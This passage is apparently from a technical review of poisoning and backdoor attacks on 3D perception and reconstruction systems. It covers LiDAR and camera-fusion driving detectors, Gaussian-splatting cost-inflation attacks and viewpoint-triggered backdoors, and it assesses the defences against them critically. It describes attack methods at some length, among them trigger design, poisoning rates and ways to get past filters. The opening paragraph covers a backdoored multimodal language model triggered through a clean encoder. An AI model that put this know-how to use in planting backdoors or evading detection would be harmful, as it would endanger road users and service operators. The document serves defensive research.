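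Checking each part of a model such as PointLLM separately may not be enough. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes an attack on models that combine a vision encoder with a language model. The language model has a backdoor that a particular word activates, but the vision encoder has not been tampered with. The attacker works backwards through the encoder to find an image whose features resemble that word's, and the image activates the same backdoor. If the attack also works with point clouds, a 3D shape could trigger the backdoor even when a scan correctly finds that the point-cloud encoder is clean.

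## LiDAR driving scenes and camera fusion

A driving model takes a LiDAR scan of about 100,000 points and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. The list may be empty or contain dozens of boxes. Most detectors of poisoned or backdoored data that were built for classifiers and encoders need one label or one feature vector per input, so a defender using them on driving scans first has to decide what to score.

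Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026) study poisoned data for connected vehicles in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, but their classifier sorts single ModelNet shapes into two classes. They found that using a generative network to make extra training shapes from poisoned data didn't remove the poison.

### Scenes, objects and boxes

Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, including 1,000 from a car and another 1,000 from a trigger on the car, and the trigger raises a feature of its own points by 10. The feature's average rises by only 0.1 if the defender averages over the whole scene, but by 5 if the defender averages over just the car and its trigger.

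Scoring objects therefore looks better, but the defender has to know where they are. Training data has labelled boxes that can be used to crop them, but at deployment the defender has only the boxes the model predicts. If a trigger makes the model miss a car, there is no box to score for that car.

The attacker's goal also affects which score would help. *BadDet* (2022) describes four goals for attacks on image detectors: creating a false object, changing one object's class, changing the class of every object in the scene, and making an object disappear. A score that flags unusually confident boxes might reveal a false object but not a missing one.

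*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* proposes two tests. The first blends the image with different backgrounds and measures how much each object's confidence score varies. An ordinary object's score depends partly on its surroundings, while the score of a false object created by a trigger stays nearly the same. The second pastes a stop sign at different places in the image. Models detect stop signs almost anywhere, but their confidence drops sharply when the sign is near a trigger that makes objects disappear, and recovers when the sign covers the trigger.

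The method's AUROC for Faster R-CNN, a standard image detector, averaged 0.849 over seven attacks on MS-COCO photographs, compared with 0.597 and 0.554 for adapted versions of TeCo and STRIP. Its results against adaptive attacks are mixed, although the paper describes it as resistant to them. When the attacker trained the model to pass both tests, AUROC fell to 0.576 for one disappearance attack, which still succeeded 75.2% of the time.

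The background test doesn't work directly on LiDAR scans. A laser pulse normally stops at the first solid surface, so merging two scans would put points where the scanner could not have detected them. A defender could still try the second test by inserting a scanned reference car at different places and deleting the points behind it.

### Scoring the whole detector

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an object by scoring the model. A detector first produces many overlapping candidate boxes, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then discards duplicates. Their method, DistScan, runs the model on clean images and counts the classes of the candidates before this step. It compares the resulting distribution $\hat B$ with the class frequencies in the training data, $\hat R$, and flags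 the model if

$$\mathrm{JS}(\hat B\,\Vert\,\hat R) > \tau,$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The candidates of a clean model should roughly follow the training frequencies. Backdoor training shifts them, even on images without a trigger.

DistScan averaged 96.99% accuracy on 288 image detectors, 72 of them clean, but this figure uses the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on those same models. AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 on these models and averaged 0.87 on 360 further models with other attacks and designs.

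They also tested ODSCAN, a method Reese and colleagues describe for recovering triggers from object detectors. ODSCAN places a candidate trigger around objects of one class and adjusts the trigger until the model assigns those objects to another class. It missed every backdoored model in the main tests, where the triggers affected whole scenes instead of turning one particular class into another.

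LiDAR detectors also produce candidate boxes, so DistScan should be easy to try on them. But the KITTI models in the attacks below have at most three classes, compared with 80 in MS-COCO, so there are fewer class frequencies to compare. The validation scans would also need a typical mix of road users, or a street full of cars could look like a backdoor that favours "car".

### Mirage

*Mirage* describes an attacker who never touches the labels or the training process and only needs to put an object where a data-collection vehicle will pass. The object appears on a few cars, which annotators correctly label "car". The model learns to associate the object with cars, so it later reports a car when a pedestrian or cyclist carries the object.

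The researchers simulated this by adding a cluster of points to one car in each of 16 KITTI scans, out of 3,260 used for training (0.5%). They had optimised the cluster's shape on their own detector. For comparison, they poisoned a separate model with a random cluster of the same size. The table shows the results for 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists carrying the cluster (%, averaged over the two classes).

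| Detector | Cluster | Reported as a car | Only disappeared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Random | 42.0 | 58.0 | 100.0 |
| PointPillars | Optimised | 73.0 | 26.0 | 99.0 |
| SECOND | Random | 56.5 | 27.5 | 84.0 |
| SECOND | Optimised | 47.5 | 27.0 | 74.5 |

On PointPillars, optimising the cluster made the detector report many people as cars instead of missing them entirely, but the random cluster was just as effective at preventing it from recognising the person. In further tests with poison rates from 0.1% to 15%, the total share of people it failed to recognise varied much less than the share it reported as cars.

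The main comparison doesn't test an unpoisoned detector on the same clusters, so it is unclear how much of the disruption results from poisoned training. Adding 1,000 points to a pedestrian might disrupt a clean detector too. This matters for detecting poisoning because only a learned response leaves evidence in the training data or the model.

The attack transferred less well to SECOND, even under easier conditions. The researchers poisoned 10% of the scans, used a larger cluster and counted a false car up to 5 m away, compared with 3 m for PointPillars. The random cluster produced more false cars at a confidence threshold of 0.1. At 0.5, the optimised cluster succeeded 25.5% of the time and the random one 8.0%.

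Each result comes from a single training seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The validation was also entirely digital. The main trigger starts as a ball 2 m across, which is larger than most pedestrians, and success rates were low for balls 1.8 m across or smaller. *Mirage* also illustrates a device that someone could build, but it is only about 0.4 m across and is designed to make objects disappear, so the 73% figure doesn't apply to it.

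### How existing defences might fare

*Mirage* argues that existing defences would struggle against the attack, but the researchers ran no experiments to check.

They expect activation clustering and spectral signatures to fail because the labels are correct, the trigger is diluted in a large scene, and an object detector has no single feature vector per scan. Dilution is less of a problem if the trainer crops out each labelled car, because the trigger could then make up a large share of that object's points. However, only 16 of the thousands of cars in the training set carry the trigger. With under 0.5% of the class poisoned, a spectral filter could easily pick a direction unrelated to the trigger.

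*Mirage* argues that an attacker can shape the cluster to pass outlier removal, and that aggressive filtering would delete the few points on distant pedestrians and cyclists. A 1,000-point cluster is also far too large for a filter that checks only 30 neighbours.

The simulated cluster might be easier to find than a real object, though. The researchers made its 1,000 points by copying 250 points four times and moving the copies by millimetres. A filter that also removes unusually crowded points might catch them. The cluster also has the same number of points at every distance, whereas a real scanner gets about a quarter as many points from an object twice as far away. A trainer could use these flaws to find edited scans, but they wouldn't help against a real object on the street.

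PointCRT and CloudFort track a single label as they corrupt or split a point cloud. On a driving scan, they would have to match boxes between the altered copies and decide how to treat boxes that disappear. *Mirage* calls this non-trivial, which seems right, but the stop-sign test shows that changes in an image detector's boxes can provide a usable signal.

*Mirage* makes a less convincing case against trigger recovery. It dismisses Neural Cleanse for assuming a small, bounded input space and one trigger per class. But the attack in *Mirage* begins with a search for a cluster of points that makes a detector report a car, and a defender could run a similar search on a suspect model. PointPillars and SECOND sort points into cells, which blocks gradients, so the search might have to work without them. The defender would also need to know how often clean detectors respond to such clusters.

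### Strong laser reflections

A physical version of the Mirage trigger would use mirrors or retroreflective film, which sends light straight back to the scanner. The trigger's points would reach the maximum intensity the sensor can record, so a trainer could look for compact groups of these saturated points on labelled cars.

*Mirage* argues that this test would cause too many false alarms because road signs also saturate the sensor throughout KITTI. However, most road signs are outside the boxes labelled as cars. Number plates and reflectors could still cause false alarms, but *Mirage* doesn't measure how often. If 1% of clean scans contained a similar group of points on a car, a search that found all 16 poisoned scans would also flag about 32 clean ones, few enough to inspect by hand. At 20%, it would flag about 650. The test would also miss many points of the simulated trigger because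 their intensities are random values between 0.5 and 1.

Other effective triggers don't saturate the sensor. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) disguised a small plate as a car sticker and coated it with a material that scatters laser light in many directions. Their reflectance formula gives the coating a value of about 0.26, where 1 would be saturated. They poisoned 15% of KITTI's training scans with simulated versions of the plate and changed the labels so that models would draw undersized boxes. They tested the models on new recordings of a car carrying the real plate.

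MOBA succeeded 90.2% to 94.0% of the time on three LiDAR detectors. BadLiDet, an earlier attack that makes small hand-designed changes to raw point clouds, succeeded 40.2% to 49.7% of the time when the researchers adapted it to the same sticker. On a fusion model, MOBA succeeded 95.9% of the time when the simulated trigger included intensity values and 81.6% of the time when it did not. The model therefore seems to learn partly from the position of the points, so a defender who inspects only intensity could miss that part of the signal.

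### Triggers in the camera image

Fusion models combine LiDAR points with camera images. MVX-Net, for example, projects each LiDAR point onto the image and attaches the visual features found there. Image areas without a LiDAR point have little influence on the result.

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that this gives some protection against ordinary image triggers. In its tests, usually only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels in a 15 × 15 patch coincided with LiDAR points, and the selection changed between scenes. Three existing image attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time on a fusion model called Focals Conv-F. But two of them succeeded more than 92% of the time on EPNet, which also uses neighbouring pixels, so the protection depends on how the model combines its inputs.

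BadFusion uses a patch whose appearance changes little when the model samples different pixels. With 15% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on MVX-Net, 90.5% on Focals Conv-F and 92.4% on EPNet. It leaves the LiDAR points untouched, so a filter that examines only those points cannot find the trigger. Adding noise to the images, compressing them and regularising the model are defences that do not detect poisoned data, and the attack on MVX-Net still succeeded at least 93% of the time against them.

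The false labels might be easier to find than the triggers. BadFusion's resizing attack shrinks the training boxes by 75%, although real cars vary much less in size. A trainer could compare box dimensions or check whether a car's points continue outside its box. BadFusion's disappearance attacks move the boxes away from the cars, so many boxes should contain few points or none. MOBA deletes the boxes instead, and a separately trained detector could find the unlabelled cars. These checks wouldn't help against Mirage, which leaves every box correct.

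### Disagreement between sensors

A vehicle with several sensors could run separate models on their data and compare the results. In a BadFusion attack, a LiDAR-only model should predict a car of normal size while the fusion model predicts a smaller one. In a Mirage attack, a camera model should predict a pedestrian where the LiDAR model predicts a car.

A fusion model doesn't necessarily check its LiDAR data against its camera images. When Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues trained MVX-Net, they put MOBA's trigger only in the LiDAR data and left the images clean, and the trigger still worked 95.9% of the time. The defender therefore needs separate LiDAR and camera models and an explicit rule for matching their boxes. The models also need to fail independently, because MOBA's sticker is visible to a camera, and an attacker who poisoned the images as well might teach the camera model the same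 false boxes.

*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) tested cross-sensor checks on real data and reports high accuracy with few false alarms. With one LiDAR and two cameras, its framework can detect an attack but can't identify which sensor was attacked. With one LiDAR and $n$ cameras, it can identify up to $n-2$ attacked sensors.

These tests involved attacks on sensors, not backdoors. In a physical backdoor attack, the sensors work correctly and the sticker is on the car, so a check for false measurements may find nothing. The defender has to compare the models' predictions instead, and neither *BadFusion* nor *MOBA* measured how well this works.

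The reverse problem arises when malware controls the sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) prioritizes protecting and verifying the sensor's software, and treats cross-sensor checks as a secondary defence against LiDAR malware. Securing the sensor would not protect against a poisoned model, because the sensor would still record the trigger accurately.

Sensors also disagree for ordinary reasons. A camera sees poorly in the dark, and LiDAR gets few points from a distant pedestrian. At ten scans a second, disagreement in 0.1% of scans would cause 36 alarms an hour. A defender could raise an alarm only when the disagreement lasts several scans, since a trigger attached to a car or person stays with it. This would filter out brief errors but delay the response, and a pedestrian in poor light might still cause a lasting disagreement.

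## Photographs altered to inflate the cost of a 3D reconstruction

An attacker can alter the photographs used in Gaussian splatting to make the reconstruction take more memory and time, whereas the attacks on classifiers, encoders and driving models all aim to cause a wrong output. The software adds Gaussians during fitting, so photographs with more apparent detail lead to a larger model.

*RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names Polycam, KIRI and Spline as companies that sell 3D reconstructions made from photographs their customers upload. An attacker could pose as a customer, or tamper with another customer's photographs, to tie up the company's graphics processors.

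### How texture becomes cost

*Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this attack. The attacker wants photographs that maximise the cost of fitting, but memory use and training time have no gradient to follow. The number of Gaussians tracks both costs closely, and it rises with the roughness of the images. The attack therefore increases a standard measure of roughness called total variation. For an image $V$ with pixel values $V_{i,j}$, it is

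$$\mathrm{TV}(V)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(V_{i+1,j}-V_{i,j})^2+(V_{i,j+1}-V_{i,j})^2}.$$

Suppose a photograph shows a plain wall where every pixel has brightness 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. Its total variation is zero, and a few large, flat Gaussians can reproduce it. If the attacker changes the pixels to 84 and 116 in a chessboard pattern, each pixel differs from its neighbours by 32 and adds about 45 to the total variation. A person would see a faint grain, but the software now needs many small Gaussians to match it. This change of 16 levels per pixel, written 16/255, is the usual limit in tests of the attack.

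Chen, Yu and colleagues ran Poison-splat at this limit on 38 scenes from three standard collections (*Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, 2026). The table shows their averages for clean and attacked photographs.

| Scenes | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | Fitting time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF-Synthetic (8 objects) | 0.29 → 0.72 | 2.5 → 9.8 | 6.3 → 10.0 |
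| Tanks and Temples (21 scenes) | 1.75 → 2.89 | 7.4 → 11.3 | 14.0 → 18.7 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 (9 scenes) | 3.19 → 7.05 | 12.5 → 24.4 | 24.7 → 40.6 |

The effect varied widely between scenes. Memory use for a synthetic hot dog rose twelvefold, from 2.3 to 28.1 GB, while a palace needed only 2% more Gaussians. An indoor scene called "room" went from 11.5 to 45.7 GB, more than many graphics cards have. When Chen and colleagues removed the limit on pixel changes, memory use for a synthetic chair rose from 2.8 to 47.4 GB. The finished models also render more slowly. In the *RemedyGS* supplement, "room" fell from 154 to 31 frames per second.

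The attacker also has to use computation. To produce attacked photographs for the RemedyGS dataset, its developers first fitted each clean scene and then ran a second optimisation with the same number of iterations, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page. Preparing an attack therefore probably takes more computation than one victim loses on one fit, though the total loss could be greater if the attacker submits the same photographs many times.

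Poison-splat is an availability attack and has no trigger. The harm occurs during fitting, so there is no hidden behaviour to search for in the finished model and no attack success rate in the usual sense. The victim will notice a large bill, but the bill doesn't show that anyone tampered with the photographs, because a clean scene can need more Gaussians than an attacked one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a clean outdoor scene with a bicycle needed 5.8 million Gaussians, while an attacked scene of a kitchen counter needed 4.6 million.

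### Caps and smoothing

The simplest defence is to cap the number of Gaussians. This limits resource use but can make the reconstruction worse than it would be with no defence. Li and colleagues measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as rendered views get closer to the clean photographs. A drop of 3 dB means about twice the squared error. On Mip-NeRF 360, reconstructions averaged 27.5 dB from clean photographs and 24.7 dB from attacked ones. With a cap, the attacked scenes fell to 22.6 dB because the roughened areas used up Gaussians, leaving too few for the rest of the scene.

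Smoothing every photograph before fitting worked better on the attacked scenes, with a PSNR of 26.4 dB, but it also blurs honest customers' photographs. On the clean chair, it reduced PSNR from 35.8 to 27.1 dB. That loss may be overstated, since smoothing the attacked photographs of the same chair gave 29.6 dB. There is no obvious reason for the same filter to do more damage to clean photographs, so the two tests may have used different settings.

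### Sorting and restoring the photographs

RemedyGS assumes that altered photographs carry abnormal fine texture, which a network can learn to recognise and remove. A detector classifies each photograph as clean or altered, and a purifier restores those flagged as altered. The rest go into the reconstruction unchanged.

The detector is a small network with four convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, followed by a linear classifier. The purifier has an encoder that compresses the image and a decoder that rebuilds it. Connections between the two carry fine detail past the compression. If $V_{\text{clean}}$ is a clean photograph and $V_{\text{poi}}$ its attacked version, the basic training goal is to minimise

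$$\big\lVert V_{\text{clean}}-g(f(V_{\text{poi}}))\big\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the decoder. Training on squared error alone tends to produce blurred images, because a blurred guess is a safe average of the possible details. Li and colleagues therefore added a measure of perceptual similarity and a second network that learns to distinguish restored photographs from clean ones. The purifier's training rewards images that this network classifies as clean.

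To train the detector, they attacked 320 scenes from DL3DV, a large collection of real-world captures, and obtained one million pairs of clean and attacked photographs. They tested it on a mixture of clean and attacked photographs from the three other collections. It correctly classified 97.4% of the photographs from NeRF-Synthetic, 99.4% from Mip-NeRF 360 and 94.0% from Tanks and Temples.

These figures don't give the false positive rate. Li and colleagues also report recall, which normally means the true positive rate, but theirs equals the accuracy on all three collections, as happens when recall is averaged over clean and attacked photographs in proportion to their numbers. If the errors on Tanks and Temples were evenly divided between clean and attacked photographs, the detector would flag 6% of clean photographs, or about 18 in a set of 300, so almost every honest customer would trigger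 some alarms.

A service could deal with this by counting the flagged photographs in each set. At the same error rate, the detector would flag about 282 photographs in a fully attacked set of 300, so a threshold of half the set would easily separate attacked sets from clean ones if errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a scene with unusual natural texture could cause many false alarms at once. Li and colleagues don't report how well the detector classifies whole scenes.

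The next table compares reconstructions from clean photographs, attacked photographs and attacked photographs after RemedyGS. The fitting times come from the supplement.

| Scenes | Measure | Clean | Attacked | After RemedyGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF-Synthetic | Gaussians (millions) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| | Peak memory (GB) | 4.3 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| | Fitting time (minutes) | 7.3 | 12.9 | 10.2 |
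| | PSNR (dB) | 33.9 | 30.8 | 33.1 |
| Tanks and Temples | Gaussians (millions) | 1.75 | 2.87 | 1.08 |
| | Peak memory (GB) | 7.1 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| | Fitting time (minutes) | 15.3 | 19.6 | 12.6 |
| | PSNR (dB) | 24.3 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | Gaussians (millions) | 3.18 | 7.04 | 2.50 |
| | Peak memory (GB) | 12.1 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| | Fitting time (minutes) | 25.4 | 40.6 | 24.6 |
| | PSNR (dB) | 27.5 | 24.7 | 27.3 |

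RemedyGS removed nearly all the extra memory use and brought quality within 1 dB of the clean result, but it removed only about half of the extra fitting time on the synthetic objects. The restored real scenes needed fewer Gaussians than the clean ones (39% fewer on Tanks and Temples), so the purifier probably removes some natural texture along with the texture the attacker added.

The detector is meant to protect genuinely detailed scenes from this loss, and in most of the published examples it does. With clean photographs of the chair and of a bonsai, PSNR was the same with and without RemedyGS. With clean photographs of a synthetic ficus, a plant with many small leaves, PSNR fell from 35.5 to 34.5 dB with RemedyGS. The detector must have flagged some of these photographs, which the purifier then altered. The drop is small compared with the 12.6 dB loss from smoothing for the same plant.

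Missing some attacked photographs seems to matter less than raising false alarms. In another test in the supplement, the researchers restored 90% of the attacked photographs of a scene and left the other 10% altered. The "room" scene then needed 1.17 million Gaussians, compared with 1.54 million for clean photographs and 7.37 million for a full attack. The chair needed 0.52 million, slightly above its clean figure of 0.50 million. A texture that appears in only a few views probably conflicts with the other views of the same surface, so adding Gaussians does little to reduce the overall error. An attacker may therefore have to alter most of the photographs, which gives a defender more evidence.

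### Removing the Gaussians instead

Spectral Defense, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, leaves the photographs alone and intervenes during fitting. It makes a similar assumption about texture but expresses it in terms of frequency. Fine texture changes rapidly across an image, so it has a high spatial frequency, and only narrow Gaussians can reproduce it. The method scores each Gaussian by

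$$W=\big(1-e^{-2\pi^2t^2\sigma^2}\big)^{\alpha},$$

where $\sigma$ is its width in the narrowest direction, $t$ is a fixed reference frequency and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the score falls for narrow Gaussians. With the default settings of $t=8$ and $\alpha=2$, a Gaussian of width 0.05 scores 0.92 and one of width 0.01 scores 0.014.

The software multiplies this score by the number of camera rays that hit the Gaussian in a sample of 48 views. Every 100 iterations, it deletes the 3% to 5% of Gaussians with the lowest products. A narrow Gaussian can therefore survive if many rays hit it, which protects some real detail. Deleting 5% each time would halve the count in about 14 rounds if fitting added no new Gaussians.

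A second part of the method penalises directional noise in the rendered images. Chen and colleagues observed that the fine detail of clean images is spread fairly evenly over all directions, while the attack concentrates it in a few. They divide the directions into $B=36$ sectors, compute the share $P_b$ of the high-frequency energy in each, and add the penalty

$$1+\frac{1}{\log B}\sum_b P_b\log P_b$$

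to the fitting loss. The penalty is 0 if the energy is evenly spread and 1 if it all lies in one sector. With half the energy in each of two sectors, it is about 0.81. The software also penalises total variation in the rendered images, the same quantity that the attacker increases in the photographs.

On average, the defence reduced the number of Gaussians by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 and memory by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3, depending on the collection. The number of Gaussians fell most for the bonsai scene, by a factor of 5.92, from 6.14 to 1.04 million. Peak memory fell most for a scene with a train, by a factor of 3.66. Fitting time recovered less well. On Mip-NeRF 360, it fell from 40.6 to 31.4 minutes, still above the 24.7 minutes for clean photographs.

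Most of the reduction for the bonsai came from pruning, which lowered the count to 1.71 million even without the two penalties. A single weight controls both penalties, so the published tests of that weight can't show how much the search for directional noise contributes.

Spectral Defense can reduce the harm without identifying the poisoned photographs or learning from examples of attacks, because it relies only on which Gaussians are narrow and rarely seen. But it doesn't score photographs or customers, so a service can't use it to refuse suspicious uploads or warn customers that someone has tampered with their files.

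It also prunes clean scenes. It reduced the number of Gaussians in clean Mip-NeRF 360 scenes by a factor of 1.8 to 4.3, and the five outdoor scenes lost the largest shares. These scenes contain a lot of grass, leaves and bark, whose real detail also requires narrow Gaussians. Chen and colleagues describe the rendering quality on clean scenes as competitive.

This makes the headline figures harder to interpret, because some of the reduction would have occurred without an attack. The table gives the number of Gaussians (in millions) for clean and attacked photographs, with and without the defence.

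| Scene | Clean | Attacked | Increase | Clean, defended | Attacked, defended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai | 1.27 | 6.14 | 4.8× | 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.7× |
| Room | 1.54 | 7.27 | 4.7× | 0.84 | 1.97 | 2.3× |
| Garden | 5.70 | 7.72 | 1.4× | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.2× |
| Tree stump | 4.49 | 10.23 | 2.3× | 1.13 | 3.50 | 3.1× |

A service that applied the defence to every customer's job would use far fewer computing resources in total, but an attacker could still increase that use. For the tree stump, the attack increased the count by a larger factor with the defence than without it. Much of the defence's benefit on outdoor scenes therefore comes from general compression rather than from countering the attack specifically.

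RemedyGS also gave better images of the bonsai and a barn, the two scenes where the comparison is fairly direct because both groups measured almost the same PSNR without a defence. RemedyGS raised it to 31.3 dB for the bonsai and 27.4 dB for the barn, compared with 29.1 and 25.9 dB for Spectral Defense. This makes sense, because Spectral Defense still fits the scene to the attacked photographs, while RemedyGS first replaces them with cleaner ones.

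### An attacker who stays close to the original

The *RemedyGS* supplement tests an attacker who knows that the defence looks for differences between clean and attacked photographs. This attacker maximises

$$\mathrm{TV}(V_{\text{poi}})+\beta\, I(V_{\text{clean}};V_{\text{poi}}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the attacked photograph reveals about the clean one. A larger $\beta$ should keep the two closer together. The researchers tried values of 1, 5 and 20 on the chair and the ficus.

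The extra term did little to weaken the attack. For the chair, the attack produced 0.90 to 0.93 million Gaussians, compared with 0.94 million for the ordinary attack, and used 6% to 10% less memory. For the ficus, it used 10% to 16% more memory than the ordinary attack. RemedyGS still reduced the number of Gaussians to the clean level or below, and brought the chair's memory use to within 6% of the clean level.

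The defender lost some image quality. After restoration, the chair's PSNR was 32.6 to 33.3 dB, compared with 34.3 dB after the ordinary attack, and the ficus's was 33.6 to 34.3 dB, compared with 35.5 dB. Structural similarity, another quality measure, was far lower than in the main tests (0.51 to 0.62 for the restored chair, compared with 0.97), but PSNR fell much less, so the researchers may have calculated structural similarity differently here.

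The test is weak evidence that RemedyGS withstands adaptive attacks. It covers only two synthetic objects and gives no detection accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the altered photographs became harder to detect. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 20 hardly changed how much computation the attack added to the reconstruction, which suggests that the term had little influence on the result. Mutual information is also an indirect way to evade a detector. For example, a photographic negative has very high mutual information with the original but is easy to tell from it. A more demanding test would have the attacker minimise the detector's suspicion score, which is possible because its developers have published the trained network.

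Chen and colleagues report no test of Spectral Defense against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew about the directional penalty could try to spread the added texture evenly over all directions, although pruning might still remove many of the resulting Gaussians.

### Trained and untrained image detectors

RemedyGS's results seem to conflict with those of Bui-Huynh and colleagues, who tested three image-forgery detectors and a general anomaly detector on Poison-splat photographs and measured AUROCs of only 0.29 to 0.50. The main difference is that Li and colleagues trained their detector on labelled examples of this attack, while Bui-Huynh and colleagues used published detectors without training them on any.

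Forgery detectors usually look for a part of a picture that doesn't match the rest, such as a face pasted in from another photograph. Poison-splat can roughen the whole picture, so there may be no pasted region or boundary to find. The anomaly detector, SoftPatch+, compares patches of one photograph with patches of others of the same scene. If the attacker has altered every photograph, the added texture is normal for that set.

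The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because Li and colleagues classified single photographs, while Bui-Huynh and colleagues scored each scene by its most suspicious photograph and included scenes in which the attacker had altered only some views. Bui-Huynh and colleagues cite RemedyGS but don't test its detector. Retraining one of the forgery detectors on Poison-splat examples would show how much of the difference comes from training.

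If training is the explanation, RemedyGS's accuracy may not carry over to a new attack. The detector does generalise to new scenes, since its training and test scenes come from different collections. It also classified at least 99% of Mip-NeRF 360 photographs correctly when the attacker could change pixels by up to 50, 100 or 150 levels. But weaker attacks should be harder to detect, and all the attacked photographs in the released dataset have a limit of 16 levels or more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a limit of 8 levels still raised the chair's peak memory from 2.8 to 5.1 GB.

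Every attacked photograph in that dataset also comes from the same Poison-splat software, so the detector may have learned the grain this software leaves rather than a general sign of inflated computation. Another attack could add texture that looks like gravel or foliage to raise the number of Gaussians, and the detector might then do no better than the untrained detectors. Spectral Defense should depend less on the attacker's software, because new texture would still require narrow Gaussians. But it would prune them just as it prunes the narrow Gaussians of a real gravel path, and the service's operators would still not know whether it had been attacked.

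## False objects and hidden changes in reconstructed scenes

Poison-splat increases the computation needed for a reconstruction, but the scene still shows what the photographs showed. Other attacks change the scene itself, and in many of them the trigger is a viewpoint. A reconstructed street might look normal from almost everywhere, while a camera at one particular spot shows a car in an empty lane. The user activates this backdoor by moving the camera to that spot, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any input to trigger it.

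There is good reason to expect such attacks to fail. A real object appears in the right place in every photograph that covers it, a property called multi-view consistency. A false object that an attacker paints into one photograph is missing from the others. The fitting software should therefore leave it out, and a defender should be able to find the photograph that doesn't match the others.

### One edited photograph

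Suppose 100 photographs show the same patch of road at brightness 100, and the attacker changes it to 0 in one of them. If the patch can have only one brightness, the edit has almost no effect, because minimizing the total squared error gives 99 and minimizing the total absolute error still gives 100.

Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *StealthAttack*, confirmed this for Gaussian splatting. They pasted a false object into one photograph of each of seven Mip-NeRF 360 scenes and fitted the scenes as usual. In renders from the edited viewpoint, the average PSNR between the object's area and the pasted picture was 13.2 dB, the same as for scenes fitted to unedited photographs.

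But the example works only if the same patch has to account for all 100 photographs and look the same from every direction. An attacker can break the first condition by putting the false object where only one camera would see it, or the second by giving it colours that change with the viewing angle.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without a visible edit. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *IPA-NeRF* by making small changes to many photographs, creating what they describe as the first such backdoor in a neural radiance field. The attack trains a copy of the model to show an illusion from the chosen viewpoint. It then renders all the training views from this copy, limits the changes to at most 32 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, and trains the real model on the results. It repeats these steps 1,000 times. The illusion image never enters the training set, so a defender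 who examines the photographs one by one will not find it.

On eight synthetic objects, the rendering from the trigger viewpoint matched a picture of the Earth with a PSNR of 25.1 dB. Ordinary test views averaged 26.9 dB, compared with 29.8 dB for an unpoisoned model. The damage was greater near the trigger. At viewpoints 13° and 15° away, the poisoned model's renderings matched a clean model's with a PSNR of only 22.4 dB, even though the attack penalises differences at those angles. When Jiang and colleagues penalised differences at only one angle in a test, quality was best at that angle and fell at the others. A defender who compared neighbouring views might therefore notice a disturbance well before reaching the trigger.

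The attack changes the photographs throughout training, so the attacker needs control of the training process as well as the data. Jiang and colleagues suggest random smoothing and differential privacy as defences but leave both to future work. The method also doesn't transfer to Gaussian splatting. When Ke and colleagues adapted it, the false object was virtually absent (13.2 dB on Mip-NeRF 360).

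### Points that other cameras can't see

StealthAttack succeeds by adding false points to the sparse point cloud from which Gaussian splatting starts. For each pixel of the false object, the attack follows the line of sight from the chosen camera into the scene and looks for the emptiest place in front of the surface that is visible there. It divides the scene into a set $S$ of small cells, adds up the opacity $\rho(s)$ of the Gaussians in each cell, and smooths the result:

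$$f(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}K_h\big(x-c(s)\big)\,\rho(s),$$

where $c(s)$ is the centre of cell $s$ and $K_h$ is a bell-shaped weight that falls with distance. The attack puts a point with the object's colour wherever $f$ is lowest along the line. The aim is to find places outside the view of the other cameras, or behind something that blocks them. No other photograph contradicts a point in such a place, so the fitting software has no reason to remove it.

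A second part of the attack adds strong random noise to all the other photographs at the start of fitting and gradually reduces it to zero. The noise is different in each photograph, which makes the photographs less consistent with one another and less likely to suppress the false object. The table shows averages for the seven scenes. An attack counts as successful if the false object reaches 25 dB and the other views lose no more than 3 dB.

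| Attacker's changes | PSNR of the false object (dB) | PSNR of other views (dB) | Successes (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photograph | 13.2 | 29.5 | 0 |
| Edited photograph and noise | 13.3 | 27.8 | 0 |
| Edited photograph and false points | 26.0 | 29.4 | 6 |
| All three | 27.0 | 27.8 | 7 |

The attack depends almost entirely on the false points. This suggests that someone who receives photographs and sparse points from the same supplier could defend against it simply by discarding the points and computing them again. Structure from motion has to match a detail in at least two photographs to place that detail in space, so it can't produce points for an object that appears in only one. The attacker would then have only the edited photograph, which on its own failed in every scene. Ke and colleagues don't test this defence, and it wouldn't help someone who downloads a finished scene.

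The attack also needs somewhere to hide the points, so taking many overlapping pictures makes a scene harder to poison. On a collection with irregular camera paths, the false object reached 29.9 dB at the viewpoints that the other cameras covered least, but only 17.5 dB at those they covered most. Across 36 scenes from three collections, the attack succeeded in 23 to 30, depending on how strict the criterion was.

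### Finished scenes from someone else

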